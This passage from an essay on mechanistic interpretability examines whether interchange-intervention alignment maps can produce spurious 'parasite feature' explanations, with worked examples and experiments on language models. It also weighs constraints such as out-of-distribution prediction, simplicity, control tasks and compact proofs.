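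A swap can use a direction halfway between the new neuron and the direction that controls the verb's number. Copying the value along this direction from the sentence about the woman into the one about the man can change the verb to "are". Someone who saw only these swaps might conclude that the subject's gender controls the verb's number, although the new neuron cannot affect anything. Real models don't need an extra neuron for this, because they already represent gender, for instance to choose between "he" and "she", and an alignment map can combine that direction with the one for number.

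Sutter and colleagues define the two directions as follows.

- A discriminative direction separates hidden states by some feature of the input. For some threshold δ_D > 0, every state with the feature lies above δ_D along this direction, and every state without it lies below −δ_D.
- A steering direction controls some aspect of the output. For some threshold δ_S > 0, the network gives one output whenever the state lies above δ_S along this direction, and the other output whenever it lies below −δ_S.

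A parasite feature results when an alignment map makes the network appear to implement an algorithm by connecting two causally independent directions.

Their theorem says that an invertible linear map can make this connection if the directions are not parallel and

gap / spread > (reach + δ_S) / (2δ_D).

The gap is the smallest distance between δ_S and the absolute value of any state's position along the steering direction. The reach is the largest of these absolute values. The spread is the largest difference along the discriminative direction between two states of the same class. The condition ensures that swaps between classes move the state far enough to change the output, and that swaps within a class do not.

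### A worked example

Suppose a hidden state consists of two values, g for gender and n for number. The network outputs "are" if n is above 0.5 and "is" if n is below −0.5. Four prompts differ only in their subject, which is "man", "boy", "girl" or "woman". All four subjects are singular, so n is −1 for each, while g is −1.1, −0.9, 0.9 and 1.1 respectively.

We can set δ_D to 0.8, and δ_S is 0.5. The gap is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, the spread is 0.2, and the reach is 1. The left side of the condition is 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5, and the right side is 1.5 / 1.6 ≈ 0.94, so the condition holds.

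The proof uses a multiplier between these two numbers, say 2. The alignment map then expresses the hidden state in terms of the latent variables g and n − 2g. To swap gender, we copy g from the source and keep the base's value of n − 2g, so if g rises by 1, n must rise by 2. The table compares the resulting verb with the output of an algorithm that writes "are" for feminine subjects and "is" for masculine ones.

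| Base | Source | State after the swap (g, n) | Network's verb | Algorithm's verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | woman | (1.1, 3.4) | are | are |
| woman | man | (−1.1, −5.4) | is | is |
| man | boy | (−0.9, −0.6) | is | is |
| girl | woman | (1.1, −0.6) | is | are |

With a multiplier of 0.5, swapping "girl" into "boy" would raise n only to −0.1, which is not enough for "are". With a multiplier of 3, swapping "boy" into "man" would raise it to −0.4, so the verb would no longer be certain.

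The mismatch in the last row shows that the theorem is missing a premise. Swapping a state with itself changes nothing, so a network can match an algorithm after every swap only if the two already agree without intervention. The listed conditions do not guarantee this agreement. The proof shows only that a swap within a class leaves the output unchanged, which does not help if the output was already wrong. The theorem for unrestricted maps does include this premise. The gender algorithm fails it, so we can reject that algorithm without an intervention by reading the model's continuation of "The woman next to the counter". Parasite features are a more serious problem for algorithms that already give the right outputs.

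Rotations are somewhat safer because they cannot magnify a difference in gender into a larger difference in number. A similar theorem for rotations applies only when δ_D is greater than the reach plus δ_S. It does not apply here, because δ_D is 0.8 and the sum is 1.5.

### Agreement and addition in real models

Sutter and colleagues looked for parasite features in four language models. Their alignment map rotates the hidden state, applies an invertible linear map to two of the resulting coordinates, and swaps one of them. This alignment map is only slightly more flexible than a rotation.

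In the first experiment, researchers trained a map on 400 pairs of sentences to try to make gender control the verb's number in Pythia-1b, then tested it on 50 new ones. The swaps strongly shifted the probabilities of singular and plural verbs in the intended direction across many layers. A plain rotation had a weaker and less consistent effect. In GPT-2 Medium, however, rotations did about as well as the more flexible map, so allowing only rotations may not prevent the problem.

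The hypothesis that gender controls number in English is implausible, but the other experiment tested a plausible algorithm for addition. Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of two-digit sums right, and it might do so by adding the ones digits, adding the tens digits, and using a separate variable to record whether to carry a one. If so, copying the carry variable from 18 + 11, which needs no carry, to 27 + 64, which needs one, should change the answer from 91 to 81.

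Earlier researchers had failed to find the carry variable with rotations. At layer 20, the more flexible map produced the predicted answers on new sums with high accuracy, with a carry changing the answer by 10. This success is little reason to think that the model normally carries in this way, because the same kind of map could also make a carry change the answer by any whole number from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6% accuracy. With 7, for example, removing a carry would change 91 to 84, which no sensible method of addition would do.

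The researchers then removed the two-dimensional subspace that the map had found and let the rest of the model run. Accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random two-dimensional subspaces left it at 99.12% on average, with a variation of 0.13 points, so the drop was slightly larger than for a random subspace but still tiny. If the ones digits are random, 45 out of 100 pairs need a carry, so a model that had lost the carry information and always left out the carry would get only about 55% of the sums right.

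Sutter and colleagues call this strong evidence, but not proof, that the model does not use the subspace. Language models can compensate for missing components, so later layers might have recovered the carry from elsewhere. The same test cannot work for gender and number, because the model does not perform that task.

They also moved prompts to many points across the two-dimensional space and recorded how the output changed. For addition, sums with and without a carry formed separate clusters, but both clusters lay in a region where moving a prompt did not change its answer. The regions that raised or lowered the answer by 10 lay further out, at right angles to the line between the clusters. This implies that copying both coordinates from a normal run, instead of just the one the map selects, would not change the answer. In the worked example, copying both g and n from "woman" to "man" gives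 (1.1, −1), and the verb is still "is".

By contrast, when the researchers trained the same kind of map on genuine number agreement, singular and plural prompts each lay in the region that produces the matching verb form. The direction that separated the prompts could also line up with the one that controlled the verb. Copying both coordinates from a normal run should then change the verb, because the values the network normally produces are enough to determine it.

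### Control and use in normal operation

We learn from a successful swap how later layers respond to the state we give them, which is enough for control. A faithful description of the computation must also correctly describe how the network gets from its input to that state.

The worked example shows why checking the later layers is not enough. With a multiplier of 1, which the theorem also allows, swapping "woman" into "man" gives the state (1.1, 1.2). If "The women next to the counter" normally produces this state, the later layers would do what they always do for a plural subject. Liu and Chen define a pernicious intervention as one whose success depends on later computation that does not occur in natural runs with the same output, so this swap is not pernicious. But changing "man" to "woman" in the sentence itself would leave n at −1, so gender does not control the verb in normal operation.

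Calling the feature a parasite therefore requires claiming that gender and number are causally independent in the network. Sutter and colleagues use "causally independent" informally and admit that it is hard to define. They offer two conditions that they think should generally be enough.

One possible condition is that the features are conceptually distinct and causally unrelated in the training data, so that a competent model should process them separately. This comes close to assuming what the experiment is meant to test. If women appeared mostly in groups in the training text, a model might learn to use gender as a clue to grammatical number, and an experiment ought to be able to discover that. The condition also doesn't fit the addition case, because whether a sum needs a carry affects its tens digit.

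The other condition is that moving along the discriminative direction does not affect where the steering direction changes the output. We can test this, but the result again depends on which variable we hold fixed. If we hold n fixed, changing g from −1.1 to 1.1 leaves the verb as "is". If we hold n − 2g fixed, the same change in g produces "are". The condition therefore only helps once we have a reason to hold n fixed rather than n − 2g.

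In the network's normal runs, changing "man" to "woman" in the prompt leaves n at −1 but moves n − 2g from 1.2 to −3.2. No change of gender in the prompt produces the combination of values that the swap creates.

This suggests a definition of independence that does not assume which algorithm the network uses. The definition is relative to a part of the hidden state and a set of inputs, both of which someone has to choose. A feature is independent of an output if copying everything in that part between normal runs that differ in the feature does not change the output in the way the algorithm predicts. The definition can give the wrong result if two real effects always cancel, or if another part of the network compensates for the change. Further experiments can uncover such errors but cannot guarantee that none remain.

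By this standard, the layer 20 subspace appears to contribute little or nothing to carrying in normal operation. Llama 3.1 8B may still have a carry variable, because it could represent one non-linearly, as Sutter and colleagues point out.

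## Further constraints and the place left for the audience

Copying the full contents of one part of the hidden state from one normal run to another exposes some misleading swaps but cannot expose them all. Researchers can rule out more explanations by asking for predictions about new inputs, limiting the alignment map's complexity, running the same method where it should fail, or requiring a proof. Someone has to decide which inputs count as new or how complex the map may be, so these tests also give the audience new ways to influence the result.

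### Prediction on unseen inputs

Geiger and colleagues accept that a contrived map can reveal a genuine implementation, so they use prediction to pick out the implementations that explain something. In their example, a child has practised with shapes and with smiling or frowning faces, and can say whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation. If she does this by judging whether the pictures in each pair are the same and then comparing the two judgements, she should still succeed when arrows replace the faces, provided she can tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If she fails, she was not judging sameness in general.

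Similarly, a new input to a network must set the algorithm's variables to the right values through the network's existing processing. There is no reason to expect this if someone built the map by assigning hidden states prompt by prompt.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to use variables they had located inside a model to predict whether it would answer correctly. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks. In indirect object identification, for example, the variable records whether the right name came first or second. Their best method, counterfactual simulation, takes this variable's value from a new sentence and inserts it into several sentences that the model has already got right. The more reliably the model then picks the name in the corresponding position, the higher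 the estimated probability that it got the new sentence right.

They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. The new inputs kept the task but changed an incidental detail. When the names came from another language, the model's accuracy fell from 98% to 83%. On these sentences, counterfactual simulation scored 0.997, the best method based on the model's confidence in its answer scored 0.767, and a probe trained on parts of the hidden state outside the variable scored 0.541.

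Another task was to judge whether an item's price fell within a range, and the change replaced dollar signs with lira signs. Here counterfactual simulation scored 0.856, against 0.631 for confidence. It scored highest on eight of ten such changes and raised the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods. Using the causal variable explains only part of this advantage, since a probe trained on that variable fell from 0.955 on familiar price questions to 0.693 on those with lira signs.

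The results also distinguished parts of the network that interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) could not. A part's IIA and its score for predicting correctness on changed inputs generally rose together, but not once IIA was close to 1. Some parts in early layers had a high IIA but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes their values easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

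Counterfactual simulation did worse than confidence on an instruction-following task with longer inputs, scoring 0.860 against 0.931. It also gave no advantage on familiar multiple-choice questions from many subjects, where researchers know little about the mechanism beyond the shared format. The method needs a proposed algorithm to start with, and the version Huang and colleagues used assumes a linear map.

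The study also did not compare rival algorithms, which matters more for the dispute about arbitrariness. It is good evidence that causally relevant variables help with prediction, but it doesn't show that false accounts predict poorly. The implausible carry variables in Llama 3.1 8B worked on sums outside their training data, so testing on new examples of the same kind is not enough. The test needs inputs for which the rival accounts give different predictions.

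### The simplicity of the map

Researchers argued about a similar problem with probes before alignment maps became common. If a probe recovers the grammatical number of a subject from a hidden state, the network may have computed it, or the probe may have learned to compute it from the words. Some researchers therefore preferred simple probes. Tiago Pimentel and others argued in reply in 2020 for using the most accurate probe available, because a weak probe underestimates how much information the hidden state contains.

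The two sides were partly interested in different properties: whether information is present at all, and whether later layers could easily use it. Only the second gives a reason to keep probes simple. The debate did not produce an agreed limit on probe complexity. Pimentel also worked on the theorem that any algorithm can be matched to any network, and Sutter and colleagues reached the same impasse over alignment maps.

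One proposal is to add the number of bits needed to describe an alignment map to the number needed to list its mistakes, and to prefer the map with the smallest total. This measures complexity and error in the same unit. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov suggested a version of this for probes in 2020.

Suppose a simple map takes 1,000 bits to describe and gives the wrong verb in 2% of swaps, while a flexible map takes 20,000 bits and is always right. Because there are only two verbs, we can correct a mistake by identifying the swap where it occurred.

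- With 1,000 swaps, the simple map makes 20 mistakes, and identifying each takes about 10 bits. Its total is 1,200 bits, far below 20,000.
- With 100,000 swaps, it makes 2,000 mistakes at about 17 bits each. Its total is 35,000 bits, so the flexible map wins.

This rule works well against the map in the theorem's proof, because the map's description keeps growing as researchers test more pairs of prompts and is no shorter than a list of the results. But the rule does little against parasite features, because a linear map that connects gender to the verb takes about as many bits to describe as one that connects number to the verb. The ranking can also depend on how many swaps we count, as in the example, and on how precisely we write down the map's numbers.

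People also disagree about what simplicity is. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, distinguish the number of entities in an explanation, its length in bits, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. These measures can rank explanations differently. Suppose one sparse autoencoder describes a hidden state with a single component out of a million, and another uses two components out of a thousand. The first description has fewer entities, but specifying the components takes about 20 bits in both cases. Counting only active components therefore rewards researchers for making the list of components longer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that switching to description length solved this problem and gave a principled way to choose the size of the list.

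Networks seem to learn in a way that favours compression, which Geiger and colleagues offer as a reason to think that simpler accounts of them are more likely to be true. A learner that has to generalise from limited examples may well end up with a compact procedure like the one people would use to describe the task. Some evidence suggests that networks start to generalise at about the time that algorithmic structure replaces memorised answers. This supports a preference for simple algorithms in explaining networks that generalise well. It gives much less support to any particular limit on the map, since a network could carry out a simple algorithm while encoding its variables in a complicated way.

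### Running the method where it should fail

A method's positive results are weak evidence if it also gives positive results when there is nothing to find. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang checked probes for this problem using control tasks, in which they gave each word an arbitrary label and trained a probe to predict it. A probe that does as well on these labels as on real grammatical categories is probably memorising words, so they recommended looking at the difference between the two scores.

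Intervention tests allow similar controls. Researchers can train the same kind of map on a network with random weights, or for an implausible algorithm. Both controls have already revealed problems, the first in the untrained Pythia models and the second in the implausible carry variables.

A third control uses a trained network that is known not to fit the account. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied small networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into a single rearrangement. Earlier researchers had proposed that the neurons in such networks respond to cosets, certain families of rearrangements, and had supported this with interventions. When Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network that the coset account could not fit, the results still appeared to support the account. The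 original results were therefore weak evidence for it, even though the experiments had been done correctly.

Controls test the method more than they test the account. If a map does much better on a trained network than on an untrained one, training has produced something relevant, but several conflicting accounts might pass the same comparison. A true account can also fail it, because when a flexible map gets a perfect score on an untrained network, the trained network can't do better, even if it uses the algorithm the account describes. After a failed control, it makes sense to discard the score and leave the account undecided.

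### Proofs as a measure of understanding

Someone who understands how a network works should be able to prove that it performs well without trying every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned this idea into a measure of how good an account of a network is. They use the account to write a program that reads the network's weights and calculates a minimum accuracy, and they prove separately that the program never overstates any network's accuracy. An account is better if it leads to a higher guaranteed accuracy or a shorter calculation, and nobody has to judge whether it sounds convincing.

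A guarantee derived from a false account is still true, but it tends to be weak because the calculation assumes the worst about everything the account leaves unexplained.

They tried this on 151 small networks that output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. In these networks, the attention given to a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and the network copies the number it attends to. The table compares three of the 102 proof strategies.

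| Proof | What it uses | Approximate operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing about the mechanism | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | The network's division into three paths | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | The whole account | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. It checks only sequences with up to three different numbers, because if the network handles those correctly, it also handles the longer mixtures made from them. The sub-cubic proof is 16 times shorter than the cubic one but weakens the guarantee much more, which suggests that the account behind it is incomplete. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be stronger for networks that fitted the account more closely.

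Wu and colleagues used the same method to compare accounts of 100 networks they had trained. The coset account guaranteed 0% for every network. A new account, which describes how the neurons work together as well as what each responds to, guaranteed nearly 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the others. It took about a third as long as brute force. For many of the networks where it failed, they found specific ways the network departed from the account. A human judge might easily have missed these departures, because every network showed the properties that earlier researchers had noticed.

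The 0% for the coset account is less damning. That account correctly described one property of individual neurons, and a rival account correctly described another. A neuron's response fits the new account if and only if it has both properties. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite the two earlier accounts as inconsistent with each other, which is fair if each is meant to describe the network's whole algorithm, but the observations behind them were compatible. Wu and colleagues treat a strong guarantee as strong evidence for an account but a 0% guarantee as only weak evidence against it, since there might be a better way to turn the account into a proof.

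Later work has extended the method to parts of networks where it had not worked. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied networks that use the Pizza algorithm for modular addition. Earlier researchers had run one layer on every input to establish what it computes, which by this standard counts as no understanding. Yip and colleagues found that the layer approximates the area under a curve by adding up rectangles, one for each neuron. This let them calculate a useful limit on the layer's error without checking every pair of numbers.

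Useful proofs are not yet possible for large networks. A proof has to allow for the worst way that small errors could combine when nobody understands their structure. Gross and colleagues found that this could make the proven limit on an error orders of magnitude larger than the error itself. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to build a proof, in principle, from a crosscoder, which breaks down the hidden states of many layers into one shared set of components. People would then not have to write a new proof for each network and task. The resulting guarantees are informative for single layers but still worthless for a whole model.

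A short proof may also depend little on what a particular network has learned. The step that lets the cubic proof skip most sequences relies on a general property of one-layer attention networks. The proofs also concern how often a network is right, so they need an exact definition of a right answer. That definition is easy to give for finding the largest of four numbers and much harder for choosing English verbs. Even so, proofs help discourage explanations that include irrelevant details. Knowing whether a prompt has an odd number of letters wouldn't help prove that the verb is right, so including that fact would only make the proof longer.

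### Truth and convenience

Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer a way to sort these constraints. They call a property of explanations a virtue if explanations that have it are more likely to be true, and a value if researchers care about it. The virtues they list include accuracy on known data, success on new data, simplicity, and the ability to explain several observations together.

Another of their virtues, which they take from the physicist David Deutsch, is being hard to vary. An explanation *E* is hard to vary if no small change to it would increase

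hv(*E*) = log Acc(*E*) − *k*(*E*)

where Acc(*E*) is the probability that the explanation gives to the observed data and *k*(*E*) is its complexity. Take the algorithm that computes the right verb and then makes a pointless check on ODD, whether the number of letters is odd. If the data are the model's ordinary outputs, deleting the check leaves Acc unchanged and lowers *k*, so the account with the check fails. If the data also include swaps made through a map designed for ODD, deleting the check loses accuracy. The account may then survive unless *k* counts the complexity of the map as well as that of the algorithm. A measure of simplicity that ignores the map would miss most of what is wrong with the ODD account.

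Success on new data most plausibly tracks truth, provided that the rival accounts make different predictions about those data. Controls track truth indirectly, by showing when a score is worthless. Simplicity is more doubtful, because a short description is always convenient but is evidence about a network only to the extent that networks tend to compute things in simple ways. Proof length is also doubtful, because it depends partly on the network's structure and partly on which proof somebody thought of.

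Ayonrinde and Jaburi also count usefulness on a practical task as a kind of success on new data. This is harder to accept, because the engineer who replaced a whole layer succeeded with a false account of it. Usefulness is evidence that an account is true only on tasks where a false account would probably have failed.

They say that choosing an explanation is value-laden and that researchers with different goals can weigh the virtues differently. A follower of Kitcher and Salmon might reply that this is the original problem again. Someone has to choose the range of inputs, the acceptable error, how to measure simplicity and how much accuracy to give up for simplicity. If those choices depend on what people want, perhaps the explanation does too.

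### Choosing a question and choosing its answer

Most of these choices help state the question. Asking whether an account predicts the verb in 95% of swaps on prompts like "The keys next to the counter" is different from asking about 99% of swaps, or about every English sentence. People can ask whichever question suits them, but the network's behaviour determines the answer.

We can check whether a set of choices has also fixed the answer by keeping the choices the same and imagining a different network. With unrestricted alignment maps, every network that does the task and meets the theorem's other assumptions passes the test for any given algorithm, so we learn nothing from the result about how a particular network works. With linear maps, the two networks built to use different variables for the task with P, Q and R gave different results. Kitcher and Salmon's relevance relation is an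 extreme case of fixing the answer, because once someone has listed Aristotle's origins as the only fact relevant to the porch light, no difference in the wiring could change the answer.

A choice can pass this check and still mislead. In sentences that begin with their subject, the subject and the first noun always have the same grammatical number. An audience interested only in such sentences can use either description, because the two are equivalent there. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the network tracks the subject in general without testing it on sentences like "Next to the keys, the counter", where the first noun is not the subject. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) makes the range explicit by producing circuits that provably agree with an image model over a specified continuous region of inputs, though somebody still chooses the region.

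Tolerance for error works the same way. Someone who requires a score of 95% and someone who requires 98% can agree that an account scores 97%. They start to disagree about the network only if one of them drops the figure and says the account is simply correct.

Simplicity needs more care because people use it for two purposes. If two accounts make the same predictions about every possible intervention, preferring the shorter one is a harmless convenience. But if their predictions differ for an experiment nobody has run, preferring the shorter one is a guess about the result. Only evidence about how networks tend to compute things can justify that guess, and the audience's interests are not evidence of that kind.

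Restricting alignment maps to linear ones similarly assumes something about how the network encodes information. A researcher may start with linear maps because they are easier to work with, but that is no reason to conclude that the network lacks a variable when a linear map fails to find it. The audience therefore has less freedom than a list of choices suggests, because some of the choices are factual assumptions.

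### An illustration in two stages

An audience could keep a large role without deciding which causal claims are true, as this invented example shows. Researchers want to know why a language model writes "are" rather than "is". The candidate explanations are the subject's number, the subject's gender and the number of letters in the prompt. The researchers agree in advance to study the hidden state at the last word in one middle layer, to use linear maps that select a two-dimensional part of it, and to require 90% on each test.

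The model's ordinary outputs rule out the crudest versions of the gender and letter-count accounts, because it writes "is" after both "The woman next to the counter" and the 23-letter "The key next to the computer".

Supporters of these accounts could fall back on versions with an added check, modelled on the algorithm with ODD. The check, on the subject's gender or on whether the letter count is odd, reverses the verb only under intervention, so both versions fit the model's ordinary outputs as well as the number account does.

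The researchers then train a map for each account and test it on new prompts. They also copy the whole two-dimensional part between normal runs that differ in only one of the three respects. The base is "The man next to the counter", which has 22 letters.

- To vary number, the source is "The men next to the counter", which also has 22 letters.
- To vary gender, it is "The woman next to the counter". This has 24 letters, so the count is still even.
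- To vary whether the letter count is odd, it is "The man next to the computer", which has 23.

In all three cases, the account under test predicts that the verb will change to "are". The table gives invented results for many prompts of these kinds.

| Account | Fit to ordinary outputs | Trained swaps on new prompts | Copies of the whole part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject's number | 99% | 97% | 96% |
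| Subject's gender, padded | 99% | 94% | 1% |
| Letter count, padded | 99% | 56% | 1% |

The gender account would have passed if the researchers had tested it only with trained swaps. It fails when they copy the whole part, because the values the model normally produces for "woman" leave the verb as "is". The letter-count account does little better than chance even on trained swaps. An unrestricted map could raise its score, but the researchers ruled out such maps before they knew which account this would disadvantage.

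They also check whether the surviving account is about the subject rather than the first noun. They take the part from "Next to the keys, the counter", where the first noun is plural and the subject is singular, and copy it into "The men next to the counter". The model switches to "is" in 93% of these cases, as it should if the part records the subject's number.

The audience now chooses from what has survived these constraints. An engineer wants to change the verb in a product that only handles sentences beginning with their subject. She needs to know the layer, the direction and how far to move the hidden state along it, but she doesn't need the test with the unusual word order. A linguist cares about that test because it separates agreement with the subject from agreement with the nearest or first noun, and she doesn't need the layer number. They receive different explanations, but both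 come from one description of the network, much as different answers can come from one of Railton's ideal texts. Van Fraassen informally described the same order, in which context selects among factors that science has already found relevant. Here, experiments on the network, rather than accepted science, establish which factors are relevant.

The linguist's and the engineer's interests can't make the gender account correct. Even a linguist writing a book about gender would have to report that gender made no difference to the verb in these tests. The engineer could use the gender swap to force the model to write "are", as long as she claims only that the swap has this effect. If the model had followed the first noun in the test with the unusual word order, the linguist's explanation would have had to change, but the engineer's could have stayed the same.

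The first stage has weaknesses that changing the audience cannot fix. It compares only the accounts someone thought to include, so a fourth might do better than the one based on the subject's number. Copying the whole part can also miss a real effect of gender. A critic who suspects this can propose an experiment in which the accounts predict different verbs, and both the engineer and the linguist would have to accept the result.
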